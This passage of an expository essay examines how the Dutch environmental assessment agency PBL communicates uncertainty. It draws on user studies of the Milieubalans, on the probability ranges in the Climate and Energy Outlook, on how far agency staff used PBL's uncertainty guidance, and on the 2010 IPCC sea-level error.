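Suppose a study finds a 50% chance that emissions will meet a policy target. According to Wardekker and colleagues, a scientist may ask how the researchers arrived at the figure and which uncertainties they included. A policymaker wants to know what it means for the available policy options, and a citizen wants to know whether it is good or bad news. The scientist's question is the easiest for a researcher to answer, but a writer who answers only that one gives policymakers and citizens a number they cannot use.

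Policymakers' needs also change as a policy develops. While a problem is new, the main uncertainties concern its causes, its boundaries and the state of the science. When the government designs a policy, the expected effects and costs matter more, and once the policy is in force, the focus moves to emission data and projections. Dutch ammonia policy is long past the first stage, so the ministry needs to hear about uncertainty in the emission figure rather than about whether ammonia harms heathland. But controversy can reopen the older questions, and an uncertainty that seems harmless now may become important later, for instance when emissions approach a ceiling.

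Some clients do not ask about uncertainty. Wardekker and colleagues advise researchers to report it anyway if they consider it essential, and to let the client decide whether to use it. Researchers can make its use more likely by explaining why the information matters, discussing with the client how to deal with it, or building it into the main message.

### What users of the *Milieubalans* wanted

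The agency applied the Guidance in the 2005 edition of the *Milieubalans*. In *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments*, Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2008) studied how readers responded to the result. After a preparatory meeting of 19 uncertainty experts, they held separate workshops for 13 researchers on particulate matter, 9 undergraduates new to the subject, 7 policymakers and 9 policy advisers. Participants typed many of their answers into a computer before discussing them, so that the most talkative could not dominate. Another 29 people, 59% of them policymakers, answered an online survey.

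Of the 27 people who answered the survey's multiple-choice questions, 70% wanted uncertainty information on the environmental effects of policy, 67% on the severity of environmental problems and 63% on whether policy would reach its goals. Only 33% wanted it on environmental quality. Almost three quarters thought the *Milieubalans* should pay more attention to the implications of uncertainty, but only 41% thought it should pay more attention to the sources and types of uncertainty.

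A team that has sorted its uncertainties by source and type in the matrix still has to translate the entries before they are of much use to the ministry. For instance, "scenario uncertainty in a model parameter" becomes "we cannot tell whether emissions were below the ceiling until somebody measures on ordinary farms".

The policy advisers were more interested in the sources and types of uncertainty, because these could show where extra monitoring or research would help. They also wanted margins on the numbers, to make policymakers aware of how uncertain some of the numbers were. Most of the policymakers preferred such details in an appendix, except on topical issues.

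Policymakers were confused by recalculated figures, which the agency had hardly thought of as a form of uncertainty. When researchers improve a method, they also recalculate the figures for earlier years. Editions of the *Milieubalans* published between 1996 and 2002 therefore gave different figures for ammonia emissions in 1995, and the changes were about as large as the margin the agency published. Readers who notice such a change may well conclude that the agency made a mistake, unless the report explains it. In the survey, 72% of respondents wanted the report to pay specific attention to recalculations.

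Van der Sluijs presented results from this research at a conference in The Hague in May 2006. According to the conference report, *Dealing with Uncertainty in Policymaking* (CPB/PBL/Rand Europe, 2008), he said that nobody had read the annex defining the agency's probability terms, and that readers had taken the terms to mean something else. The day before, the state secretary for the environment, Pieter van Geel, had mentioned these strictly defined terms when describing how the agency had learnt from the De Kwaadsteniet affair.

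The samples were small, and the participants were probably more interested in uncertainty than most of their colleagues. The policymakers gave up four hours for a 25-euro book token, and the researchers had deliberately favoured people who reviewed drafts of the *Milieubalans*. People also do not always use the information they ask for. Wardekker and colleagues mention preliminary results from another study, in which policymakers were often unaware of uncertainty information or did not know what to do with it. In the master's thesis *Perceptions of uncertainty on the science-policy interface*, Dutch practitioners also describe a mismatch that causes misunderstandings and makes assessments less useful.

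### Which layer it goes in

The unread annex was not unusual. Kloprogge and colleagues cite one study in which members of parliament read a quarter of a policy text on average, and another, under more realistic conditions, in which policymakers read 9%. Readers spend most of their time on the summary, introduction, conclusions and recommendations, and use these to decide whether to read anything else. Most of the information on uncertainty is usually in the other chapters.

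Kloprogge and colleagues therefore recommend "progressive disclosure of information", an idea from the design of decision software. The writer divides the publication into layers, from a press release on the outside to a technical appendix on the inside. The outer layers explain in ordinary language what the uncertainty means for policy, as part of the main message. The inner layers cover its sources, its size and the methods behind the estimates, and can use technical terms. The ammonia team might divide its material like this:

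| Layer | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Press release | Emissions may have exceeded the ceiling, and only new measurements can settle the matter |
| Summary and conclusions | Both estimates, the chance of exceedance with each, and what this means for a decision on further measures |
| Chapters | Why the two research groups disagree, the 95% ranges, the assumption that farmers follow the spreading rules, and the ammonia from crops that the model leaves out |
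| Appendices and background report | The Monte Carlo analysis, the matrix with its companion table, and the pedigree scores |

Each layer has to make sense to someone who reads nothing else, so a summary that uses probability terms should define them. Some readers skip text boxes, so Wardekker and colleagues advise against putting anything in them that readers need to interpret the main text. They usually count a talk as an outer layer, since the audience cannot turn back a page.

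The layers may differ in detail, but they must all have the same implications. Kloprogge and colleagues warn that footnotes in technical appendices have repeatedly become "dynamite" when discovered, destroying the credibility of the risk assessments they appeared in. If the ammonia team's press release announced compliance, a journalist who found the second estimate in the appendix would have a better story than the press release.

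### Words, numbers and graphs

Most people understand and remember words better than numbers, so words suit the outer layers. Their weakness is that "likely" means different things to different people. The agency tried to solve this with a fixed scale, adapted from the IPCC's:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% |
| Very likely | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Fifty-fifty; about 50% | 33–66% |
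| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% |

In the workshops and the survey, Wardekker and colleagues tested several Dutch terms for the middle category by asking people which range of probabilities each one suggested. The median answer for "fifty-fifty" was 40–60%, which is narrower than the intended range but lies within it. Some people took the term to mean anything from 0 to 100%, presumably in the sense of "who knows?". A literal translation of the IPCC's older term, "medium likelihood", did much worse. The median answer was 50–75%, and individual answers for the lower limit ran from 0 to 80%.

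In the ammonia estimate, the chance of exceedance with the higher emission factor is 65%, just inside the "fifty-fifty" category. Most readers would take "fifty-fifty" to mean at most 60%, and would miss that exceedance is almost twice as likely as compliance. Wardekker and colleagues suggest adding information when a probability is near the edge of this category.

The seriousness of an event also affects how people interpret probability terms. Wardekker and colleagues cite research by Patt and Schrag (2003), in which people took an "unlikely" hurricane to be less probable than an "unlikely" rain shower. Speakers tend to choose stronger words for serious events, and listeners correct for this. A writer who uses a fixed scale doesn't exaggerate, but readers still make the correction and so may underestimate serious risks. The simplest remedy is to print the number next to the term. Even then,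 the scale can't express recognised ignorance, such as the unknown amount of ammonia from crops, because there is no probability to translate.

Numbers are more specific than words but harder to remember, and they can suggest precision that does not exist. Wardekker and colleagues illustrate this with a museum attendant who says a dinosaur bone is 50 million and 12 years old, because it was 50 million years old when he started work 12 years ago. They also warn against the opposite mistake of giving a range too wide to be proved wrong.

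Writers also need to explain what a number refers to. A range can run between the lowest and highest conceivable values, cover 95% of the probability, or come from a "what if" calculation. Readers can misunderstand even a familiar percentage. The conference report describes a survey in which pedestrians in several large cities mostly took a 30% chance of rain tomorrow to mean that it would rain 30% of the time, when forecasters mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow.

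Graphs can show a lot at once, and most people easily understand a band around a line. But if the vertical axis starts at 60 instead of 0, the same band looks much wider, and readers often overlook the broken axis. Wardekker and colleagues consider probability curves harder to read than bands, and recommend that figures be shown before publication to people who do not know the subject. They also want writers to name the uncertainties that a graph leaves out, which for the ammonia estimate would include the dispute about the emission factor.

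### One conclusion, written twice

A poor version of the ammonia team's conclusion might read:

> Ammonia emissions were 120.4 kilotonnes last year. The Netherlands therefore complied with the ceiling of 128 kilotonnes. These figures are subject to uncertainty.

The decimal is meaningless with a margin of 20 kilotonnes, and "therefore" ignores the margin altogether. The last sentence is true of nearly every figure the agency publishes, so it gives the minister no reason to doubt this one in particular. An improved version would be:

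> We do not know whether ammonia emissions stayed below the legal ceiling of 128 kilotonnes last year. Our best estimate is 120 kilotonnes, with at least a one in five chance that emissions exceeded the ceiling. Some researchers believe that more ammonia escapes during manure spreading than we assumed. If they are right, emissions were about 132 kilotonnes, and the chance that they exceeded the ceiling is about two in three. New measurements could settle this but would take two years, so any earlier decision on further measures has to allow for both possibilities.

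The first sentence holds whichever research group is right, which makes it a robust conclusion in the guide's sense. The minister can also see from the second estimate how far emissions may have exceeded the ceiling. According to Van der Sluijs, policymakers consider the size of an exceedance just as important as its probability. The improved version is longer, but a press officer could use the first sentence on its own without misleading anyone.

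### What officials asked for in 2006

The agency, the economic planning bureau CPB and the research organisation RAND Europe organised the conference at which Van der Sluijs spoke. Researchers and senior officials from several ministries attended. The organisers had hoped to produce guidance for policymakers, but participants decided it was too early for that.

Laura van Geest, the treasurer general at the finance ministry, asked for sensitivity analyses that show whether an estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. When the cabinet considers compensating households for a loss of purchasing power, it helps to know whether the loss is more likely to be larger or smaller than forecast. She was less sure that policymakers would use full probability distributions. She also warned that refining a model can increase false certainty, because policymakers cannot really see its limitations.

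Reneé Bergkamp, a director general at the agriculture ministry, faced a different problem during the bird flu outbreak of 2003, when experts contradicted one another while the ministry had to act at once. The ministry later set up an independent expert group, whose full advice goes to parliament. This gives officials one authoritative assessment, but Petersen and Marjolein van Asselt warned in their conclusions to the conference report that people may treat such a consensus as certainty.

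CPB's experience suggests that a scenario's name can affect whether politicians use it. In the early 1980s, the bureau gave politicians a "high" and a "low" scenario for economic growth, and a political working group recommended a middle course. CPB later called its scenarios "favourable" and "cautious", and since 1994 governments have based their budget plans on the cautious one. Henk Don, the bureau's former director, listed the wording among the lessons learnt. The word "cautious" made the scenario's purpose clear, though it was probably not the only reason governments chose it, since politicians also find windfalls easier to handle than setbacks.

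Participants also voted on their general attitude to uncertainty. According to CPB/PBL/Rand Europe, most policymakers wanted scientists to quantify uncertainty and keep facts and values apart, whereas most scientists saw uncertainty as an opportunity for a more democratic debate. However, the report's own annex says that policymakers chose quantification only "slightly more often", and Wardekker and colleagues found that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

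### Strategic use and trust

Some doubt that officials should see the uncertainty at all. *Communicating Uncertainty* (2009), a study of Swedish civil servants and scientists, describes a "separation model", in which experts discuss the uncertainties among themselves and then give politicians a clear-cut message. Dutch users shared some of the concern behind this model. Participants in the 2008 study said that uncertainty information could complicate negotiations and weaken policy proposals, and that too much of it could paralyse decision-making. Some suspected researchers of using uncertainty to avoid giving a definite answer.

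Readers do use uncertainty information strategically, and participants mentioned undermining unwelcome proposals as one of its uses. Kloprogge and colleagues explain that readers who dislike a conclusion may search the report for weak points, while those who like it tend to skip the uncertainties. They cite research on how supporters of genetically modified organisms attacked the credibility of scientists who had published preliminary signs of harm.

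A clear-cut message offers little protection against this, because a determined opponent will read the appendix. De Kwaadsteniet knew RIVM's models from the inside and based his argument on the lack of published margins. The guide advises working out beforehand who might use the uncertainty and how. In the ammonia case, the farmers' organisation could quote the 120 kilotonnes and the nature organisation the 132. The team cannot prevent selective quotation, but if both figures are in the summary, anyone who quotes only one is easy to correct.

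Many scientists also fear that reporting uncertainty will make the public panic or lose trust. Wardekker and colleagues cite psychological research by Kuhn (2000), in which information about uncertainty did not change the average perceived risk. However, some ways of presenting it made it easier for people to dismiss a risk or to justify greater concern. The finding on average perceived risk is reassuring about panic, but it does not measure trust.

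*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. This is another reason to print the number next to the term. However, the participants were members of the public, and an official whose policy depends on the figure may react differently.

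False certainty can also do harm. At the start of the 2003 bird flu outbreak, the agriculture minister said the strain was not dangerous to people. It later proved transmissible to humans, and a vet who had worked at an infected farm died. Bergkamp believed that openness, including about uncertainty, had helped maintain consumer confidence during the earlier BSE (mad cow disease) crisis. But she was judging her own ministry, and the Netherlands had also acted quickly, so it is hard to tell how much the openness contributed.

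Several participants in the 2008 study complained that environmental reports stress their uncertainties while reports in other fields, such as economics, mention few or none, so by comparison environmental problems look less certain than they are. The agency cannot correct this by itself, because making its own reports more careful worsens the comparison. Petersen and Van Asselt recommended in the conference report that ministries add a section on uncertainty to every analysis they carry out or commission, which would at least apply the same standard to everyone.

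## Uncertainty in a routine report: the Climate and Energy Outlook

Every year the agency has to explain uncertainty to politicians in the Climate and Energy Outlook, its projection of Dutch emissions and energy use. One of the main results is the projected fall in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, which the agency gives as a range, along with the chance that the country will meet its legal target.

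### The Outlook's role in climate policy

Under Dutch law, emissions in 2030 must be at least 55% lower than in 1990, and the country must be climate neutral by 2050. The Climate Act also requires regular monitoring, which is the Outlook's main purpose. PBL's *Grote kloof tussen ambitie en beleid richting 2040; emissiereductie 2030 stagneert* (2026), which announces the newest edition, calls the Outlook an important instrument for holding climate policy to account.

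PBL writes the Outlook with Statistics Netherlands, RIVM and the applied research organisation TNO. According to the English summary of the previous edition, PBL's *Climate and Energy Outlook of the Netherlands 2025* (2025), the government agency RVO supplies data on subsidies and other policy instruments, and Wageningen University & Research makes the projections for farming and land use.

The main client is the Ministry of Climate Policy and Green Growth, which is also responsible for most of the policies PBL assesses. Its policy officers send PBL their plans, use the results to see how close those plans would bring the country to its targets, and work on new plans for the next round. The government also relies on PBL's figures in its yearly policy memorandum, such as the *Klimaat en Energienota 2025* (2025).

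The Climate Act requires the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, to comment on a draft of that memorandum. In Raad van State's *Concept Klimaat- en Energienota 2026* (2026), the Council used the Outlook to point out that the chance of meeting the 2030 target had not grown over the past year. The cabinet wanted to wait until spring 2027 before deciding how to speed up the cuts. The Council advised it to state in the memorandum itself which measures it was considering.

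### How PBL makes the range

Thirza Bolhuis describes the method used for the 2024 edition in *Perceptions of uncertainty on the science-policy interface*, her 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. PBL models the effects of government policy on electricity, industry, buildings, transport, agriculture and land use, which produces a single value for each year. For a few reference years, including 2030, PBL adds a range calculated with an adapted form of Monte Carlo analysis, the technique the ammonia team used for its emission factor.

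PBL varies different inputs for different sectors. They include how well the government carries out its policies, how much effect those policies have, and the uncertainty in the models. PBL also varies energy and carbon prices, economic growth, population, technology, the weather and relevant policy abroad. Where the modellers lack the time, money or data to quantify an input properly, they use expert judgement to estimate a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, meaning they see a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. They also need expert judgement to estimate what new policies will achieve, and have to do this every year on a very tight schedule.

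The width of the national range depends on how PBL handles links between sectors, as well as on the inputs. Suppose emissions from industry and electricity are each uncertain by plus or minus 5 megatonnes. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is uncertain by about 7 megatonnes, less than the sum of the two margins. If a change in the gas price pushes both sectors in the same direction, the margin is closer to 10.

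PBL leaves out future policy, changes in monitoring methods and definitions, technologies that would transform the energy system, and extreme events such as wars and disasters, which Bolhuis notes are not necessarily unlikely. Leaving out changes in monitoring methods could confuse readers, as recalculated figures had already done in the *Milieubalans*.

Leaving out future policy makes sense in a report that has to show where present plans lead, but the range and the chance of meeting the target then apply only if the government does nothing beyond the plans that PBL included. The government's nitrogen package of 26 June 2026, for example, came too late for the 2026 edition. *PBL ziet verduurzaming stagneren, doel 2050 wordt enorme opgave*, a report on that edition by the news agency ANP, says that the climate minister, Stientje van Veldhoven, is considering extra measures for 2030, and that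 when asked whether she would take painful ones, she replied that the question was whether parliament would.

### The figures for 2030

The Outlook has two ranges for 2030. The first, the baseline, covers policy that the government had worked out by 1 January of the year of publication, and the second adds other plans that are concrete enough to calculate. The figures for the 2025 edition come from PBL's *Klimaat- en Energieverkenning 2025* (2025), the full Dutch report.

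| Edition | Baseline | With additional plans | Chance of reaching 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45–53% | 47% to just under 55% | under 5% |
| 2026 | 46–53% | 47–54% | under 5% |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a target above the upper end has less than a 5% chance of being met. A more precise figure requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If it is normal, the 2026 range with additional plans has a centre of 50.5% and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. The target is then just over two standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of meeting it is roughly 2%.

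PBL describes the chance as "heel erg onwaarschijnlijk", literally "very, very unlikely", and prints "less than 5 percent" next to it. This follows the advice to combine words with numbers, and the number is needed because the agency's published scale had no term for chances under 5%. But the number is easily lost when others repeat the finding. The summary of the Raad van State opinion and the ANP report both give the verbal description without the 5%. The omission does little harm when the chance is so small, but it would matter much more with a term like "fifty-fifty".

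PBL is less careful about the target for renewable energy. With additional plans, it expects renewables to supply 32–38% of energy in 2030, and concludes that this is "too little" to meet the 39% target. If this range also covers 90% of the probability, there is still a small chance of meeting it, as there is for emissions.

Other conclusions hold across the whole range. For 2040, PBL projects an emission reduction of 61–72% with additional plans, against a European ambition of 90%. The range is 11 percentage points wide, compared with 7 for 2030, but even its upper end is far below the ambition. The Netherlands also has a European emission budget for sectors such as transport, buildings and agriculture. PBL's *Reaching the 2030 climate goal is extremely unlikely*, on the 2025 edition, puts emissions from these sectors at 781–816 megatonnes over 2021–2030, so even the upper end is within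 the budget of 829.

Probabilities are more useful when a target lies within the range. In spring 2025, PBL's projection for 2030 was 45–52%, and the ministry proposed extra measures to save 10 to 12 megatonnes. The campaign group Greenpeace (2025) reports that these would have moved the range to 50–57%, so that it again included the target. Greenpeace also cites PBL's estimate that the country needed to save another 16 megatonnes for a 50% chance of meeting the target, and 24, half as much again, for a 95% chance. The package fell short of both amounts. If the 50–57% range is treated as a bell curve, the chance of meeting the target would have been only about one in four.

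### The Outlook compared with the Guidance

Communication is the easiest of the Mini-Checklist's six themes to recognise in the Outlook. The summary gives the range and the probability, and the main conclusion is robust. The theme of relevant uncertainties is visible in the inputs that PBL varies and in its explanation of what it leaves out.

The law largely settles the framing and the indicators, because PBL has to assess progress towards targets that politicians chose, and each target has its own measure. A team could reasonably give this as its reason for stopping at the Mini-Checklist, as the ammonia team did with the national emissions total. PBL still looks beyond the 2030 target by reporting how much energy the country imports and urging the government to adopt policies that keep reducing emissions after 2030.

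The ministries and partner institutes contribute plans and data, but the role of other stakeholders is less clear. Bolhuis recommends consulting stakeholders on the assumptions and the expected effects of policy, though she concedes that PBL and the ministry may not have the resources to do this.

The knowledge base is the weakest theme. A reader cannot tell how much of a range of 47–54% comes from measurements and how much from expert judgement. Bolhuis found that policy officers were interested in the uncertainty due to expert judgement, which PBL does not report precisely. The scientists who reviewed RIVM's models in 1999 made a similar complaint about its published margins. Pedigree scores could provide this information, but somebody would have to produce them for dozens of inputs on the same tight schedule.

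The range presents nearly all uncertainty as being at the statistical level. An expert who gives a 5–95% range for the carbon price in 2030 is assigning probabilities to something that another analyst might classify as scenario uncertainty. The Outlook comes closest to presenting scenario uncertainty in its separate ranges with and without additional plans, since PBL gives no probabilities for which set of policies will apply. PBL names wars, disasters and transformative technologies but does not estimate their effects, so these are recognised ignorance. The range also cannot show value-ladenness.

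PBL also gives some warnings in words. In 2026 it called further delays in building energy infrastructure a serious risk, and attributed existing delays to shortages of technical staff, long permit procedures, and scarce materials and space. A warning like this helps the government because it identifies something policy can influence, whereas the range combines the effects of the weather with those of policy execution, which ministers partly control.

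### Fifteen readers of the Outlook

Bolhuis studied how people who make and use the Outlook understand its uncertainty. In spring 2025 she interviewed nine researchers at PBL and six policy officers at the climate ministry. They read an excerpt with text and a graph of the range. She asked how certain they were that the country would meet the target, whether they could express this as a percentage, and how much certainty would be enough. She then showed them a second version that also stated the probability. The two versions followed the styles of the 2023 and 2024 editions.

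Fifteen interviews about one report can show different ways of reading a range, but not how common each is. Bolhuis found participants through existing contacts and referrals and stopped when nobody referred her to anyone new, so she may have missed some views. She was a paid intern at PBL, and she acknowledges that participants may have adapted their answers depending on whether they saw her as one of their group. She coded the transcripts alone. Participants were not all asked exactly the same questions, so someone who did not mention a subject may still have considered it important.

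Most participants could not give a short definition of uncertainty, and one researcher could not define it at all. Three of the nine researchers and four of the six policy officers equated it with the range around the target. Five researchers and three policy officers spoke more generally about a future that nobody can know. With groups this small, the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

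All 15 participants said the excerpt was easy to understand. But when Bolhuis asked for the probability of meeting the target, eight, including six of the nine researchers, said they could not read it from the excerpt. The percentages that participants gave ranged from about 5% to 50%. One policy officer preferred not to answer.

Participants who tried to work out the probability compared the target with the ends of the range. In Bolhuis's example, the range is 49 to 59, and a reader would put the chance of 50 or lower at 10% because 50 is a tenth of the way along. This treats all values in the range as equally likely and ignores the chance of a result outside it. If the ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles and the values between them are equally likely, the chance is 14%. If the values follow a bell curve instead, it is about 9%. The participants who declined to give a figure had good reason,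 because the excerpt did not give the distribution.

This is also one reason the split did not follow the two groups. Someone at PBL and someone at the ministry could use the same method and arrive at different answers, or both decide that the information was insufficient, since knowing how models work does not tell a reader what the missing distribution is. The groups also included people in different roles and from different policy fields.

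Their jobs had more influence on what they valued. Seven of the nine researchers mentioned scientific quality, but only one of the six policy officers did. Researchers wanted a message that was both clear and nuanced, and found this hard to achieve. Policy officers wanted PBL to be open about its assumptions and stay politically neutral. Four policy officers also brought up the legal context, compared with two researchers, probably because the ministry has to answer for a missed target.

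Bolhuis asked which distinctions between uncertainties matter for policy. All 15 participants considered it relevant whether policy can influence an uncertainty, and many also considered its size relevant. None distinguished between statistical and scenario uncertainty or the other levels in the Guidance's matrix. The matrix, in turn, has no column for whether the government can control an uncertainty. Bolhuis suggests that participants may not know such typologies, may find them too extensive, or may use them without mentioning it. Her interviews don't show which explanation is right, but a column for control would be easy to add.

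### What a stated probability changes

The answers varied less after participants saw the version with the probability. Researchers thought the probability made the result easier to interpret, especially for people who seldom read such graphs. Both groups said it made the debate less binary. Previously, policy officers had focused on whether the target was inside or outside the range. Now, one participant said, "we have a whole array of options and can aim for specific chances." PBL's estimates of 16 and 24 megatonnes in 2025 provided this kind of information.

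The result is plausible but not surprising, because people who have just read a probability can repeat it. It does not show that they understood how PBL had calculated the figure or what the figure left out. Participants also saw the range before the probability, so some may have understood the subject better by the time they reached the probability.

Bolhuis is cautious about the benefits, warning that a stated probability may draw attention away from aspects of uncertainty that are hard to quantify, such as the role of values in the assumptions. Policy officers told her that it was unclear where the probability came from, and that it should not overshadow the spread or the distance to the target. One participant preferred the older graph because it showed this distance clearly.

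Her evidence for the warning is indirect, because the interviews did not test whether people thought less about other uncertainties after seeing the probability. But many participants equated uncertainty with the range, though they were also interested in things PBL leaves out of it, such as political change and war abroad. If a reader takes "under 5%" to include everything that could happen, a more precise probability strengthens the misunderstanding. PBL could reduce this risk by stating next to the probability that the estimate assumes no new policy and no extreme events.

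### Strategic use

Most of the researchers told Bolhuis that politicians adapt information about uncertainty to suit their own case. In one participant's experience, the coalition uses the Outlook to argue that it is doing well, and the opposition uses the same information to demand more action. Another said that politicians and officials pick a single value even when PBL provides only a range. Participants also said that policy officers want their own measures chosen, and may describe them too favourably or ignore key uncertainties.

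Uncertainty can also give politicians a reason to wait. Participants said that politicians do not want to spend money on measures that may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. Waiting can be sensible, since every minister has other goals to pay for, but politicians can also cite the same uncertainty range to postpone an unpopular decision.

Bolhuis concludes that researchers have limited influence over what happens to their information. However, she interviewed no politicians, partly because she expected them to defend a political position instead of giving their own interpretation. Her account of strategic use therefore comes from people who observe politicians at work, and she did not check it against debates or decisions.

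One reaction to the 2026 edition shows how a range can become a single figure. On the day of publication, the Dutch renewable energy association NVDE declared in *Halvering uitstoot is prestatie van formaat* (2026) that emissions will have halved by 2030, and that the Outlook confirms this. A 50% cut is close to the middle of both ranges. Assuming a bell curve, the chance that emissions will fall by at least half is about 40% in the baseline and 60% with the additional plans.

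## How far the guidance was used, and what staff thought of it

Readers of the Outlook can see that PBL thinks about uncertainty, but they can't tell whether the team filled in a Mini-Checklist or found it helpful. The evidence on how staff used and judged the Guidance comes mostly from people who wrote it or worked at the agency. They had an interest in its success, though several of their findings are unflattering.

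### The first five years

Five years after the agency adopted the Guidance, *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) reported that teams were using it increasingly, though not yet fully in all projects. It also reported that attitudes to uncertainty had changed and that the agency's reports communicated uncertainty better than before.

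All five authors had helped to build the Guidance, so their admission that its use was incomplete is more credible than their praise. Their summary gives no figures. "Increasingly" could describe a rise from 10% to 20% of projects or from 50% to 90%. "Not fully" could mean that some teams ignored the Guidance, or that they stopped after the Mini-Checklist, which is proper in a small study with a minor uncertainty. If some teams ignored it, a formal rule had not been enough to ensure its use, since the Guidance was already part of the agency's quality assurance system.

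The better reporting may also have had other causes. RIVM had promised the minister in 1999 that it would publish its margins of uncertainty, and outside scientists were watching its work. The agency might have improved its reports somewhat without the checklist.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues also applied the Guidance to disputes about the risks of particulate matter, the fine dust in polluted air. They found that advisers and policymakers who discussed the uncertainties together came to understand them better, including what they meant for policy. Because the benefit they describe comes from the discussion, a project leader who fills in the form alone would probably get much less out of it.

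### A second guidance, on participation

The Guidance recommended involving stakeholders as a way of dealing with uncertainty, and the agency decided to develop this advice in a separate document. *Stakeholder Participation Guidance for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (Hage and Leroy, 2008) is meant for project leaders and is organised around five questions: why the project leader wants participation, what it should be about, how much there should be, who should take part, and how. The Dutch edition came out in July 2007 with a checklist and a practical guide.

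Kunseler quotes a 2010 study in which Hage and others asked the agency's researchers what they thought of stakeholder participation. Their main motive for it was to win support, with learning from stakeholders a clear second. They hardly mentioned dealing with uncertainty, although this was the main reason for writing the document.

A team's motive for involving outsiders affects what it learns. If the ammonia team invites the farmers' organisation to comment in order to keep it from attacking the report, the team can truthfully write that it involved the farmers, but it may never ask whether they follow the spreading rules. It would then learn nothing about the 5 kilotonnes that could be missing from its estimate.

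Kunseler reports that Wardekker and colleagues found that the agency's researchers tended to see uncertainty as undesirable but inevitable, and preferred to quantify it in order to reduce it. A large minority thought uncertainty could help put the role of science into perspective. Van Asselt and Rotmans had reported a similar leaning among the agency's modellers in 2002. Most scientists at the 2006 conference in The Hague voted the other way, but they were not a sample of the agency's staff.

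This preference is compatible with the change in attitude that the developers reported, because people can take uncertainty more seriously and still mainly want to put a number on it. Numbers also have considerable advantages, as policy officers' reactions to the Outlook showed. But researchers who want numbers will probably spend their time on the statistical column of the uncertainty matrix and neglect the disputes and gaps that do not fit there.

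### The Sustainable City

In *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (2011), Petersen, Cath and colleagues, a group of agency staff and some outsiders, examined what had changed in two projects. One was on long-term options for Dutch sustainable development policy, and the other, which they covered in more detail, was on urban development. They wrote that the agency had "unwittingly" begun to leave a "technocratic" model of advice after the 1999 affair.

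Kunseler was a full member of the team for that project, "The Sustainable City", from 2008 to 2010. The team assumed at the outset that urban policy was too fragmented and took too little account of side effects. It brought together experts with different disciplines and opinions to develop images of a desirable city in 2040. The participants then worked backwards from 2040 to determine which actions would be needed and when, a method known as backcasting. The team combined the results with its own model calculations and presented them as narratives rather than as a single forecast.

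In the ammonia example, the law had already defined success as a total below 128 kilotonnes, but nobody had defined a good city. Outsiders could therefore influence the study's aims as well as supply data. This is much closer to what Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind than a request for comments on a draft.

Petersen and colleagues concluded that openness to other ways of working had become visible, but that the introduction of post-normal science was still at an early stage. They also found several paradoxes in putting it into practice. Kunseler, drawing on their article, adds that the agency had to change its working procedures, which is slow and naturally meets resistance.

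The two projects are weak evidence about routine work because both explored long-term options, which left room for different visions of the future. A team that updates an emission figure every year has much less room for them. It could adopt the Mini-Checklist without working anything like the Sustainable City team, or work like that team without adopting the checklist.

The article partly provides the evaluation that Janssen and colleagues had promised when the agency introduced the Guidance. It assesses a change in working style but does not test whether the checklists led to better estimates or decisions. Petersen and colleagues call their perspective a combination of insider and outsider. Three of them, including Petersen and Kunseler, are listed at PBL, and a fourth, Van der Sluijs, had led the Guidance project from Utrecht. The main outsider is therefore Albert Cath, a consultant in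 Amsterdam.

### The wrong percentage

In early 2010 the agency became involved in a scandal about a 2007 IPCC report, which said that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure was 26%. The 55% also included the 29% of the country that is at risk of river flooding.

Accounts differ on who added up the figures. Dutch News' *Anger over second climate panel error* (2010) reports that PBL supplied them and that its spokesman told a newspaper the IPCC had added them up. A spokesman for the environment ministry also blamed the IPCC. But The New Republic, an American magazine, reported after the inquiry that the Dutch government had added them up and that the IPCC had trusted it. People had apparently noticed the mistake earlier. *Netherlands adds to UN climate report controversy* (2010) reports that the ministry's spokesman admitted a correction had been "on the agenda several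 times" but nobody had made it.

An uncertainty checklist offers little protection against this sort of error. The 55% was a reasonable figure for the area at risk of flooding, but it had the wrong label. Somebody who compared the sentence with its source could have corrected it in a minute, while adding a margin of error would not have helped.

Jacqueline Cramer, who had chaired the 1999 symposium, was now environment minister. She told parliament that she would accept no more mistakes and asked PBL to check the IPCC's regional chapters. PBL had itself provided data for the report it was reviewing, and Kunseler writes that climate sceptics at first considered the review illegitimate for this reason.

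Maarten Hajer, the agency's director, responded by opening up the process. PBL set up a web page where anyone could report a possible error, and gave the IPCC authors a chance to reply. Internal and external reviewers checked the work, supervised by the Dutch academy of sciences. According to PBL (2010), the website brought in 40 responses, three of them directly relevant.

The page drew only three useful responses. The stronger argument for it is that critics could no longer complain that nobody had asked them. Many climate scientists, including some at PBL, still thought it irresponsible to engage with sceptics and lay people. Kunseler reports that the approach restored the credibility of PBL and of climate science, but her sources for this are publications that Hajer wrote or co-wrote, and he was judging his own decision.

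In *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), PBL upheld the main warnings in the IPCC report but criticised how the IPCC had reached some of its summary statements, and asked it to make expert judgements more transparent. PBL also noted that the summaries tended to single out the most important negative effects of climate change, an approach IPCC governments had agreed to. It recommended that the next report summarise the full range of effects, with the uncertainties, and that the IPCC invest more in quality control.

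RIVM's own reviewers had given it very similar advice about expert judgement in 1999. By 2010 the agency could evidently recognise undocumented judgements in other people's work. This is some evidence that it had learned, though such judgements are easier to spot in a report one did not write.

Hajer wrote in a November 2011 blog post, which Kunseler reproduces, that "two times we needed a crisis". He said the first crisis gave the agency a new approach to uncertainty, and the second a new vision of open assessment. He thought the use of these open methods inside the agency received less attention than it deserved.

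### Openness and objectivity

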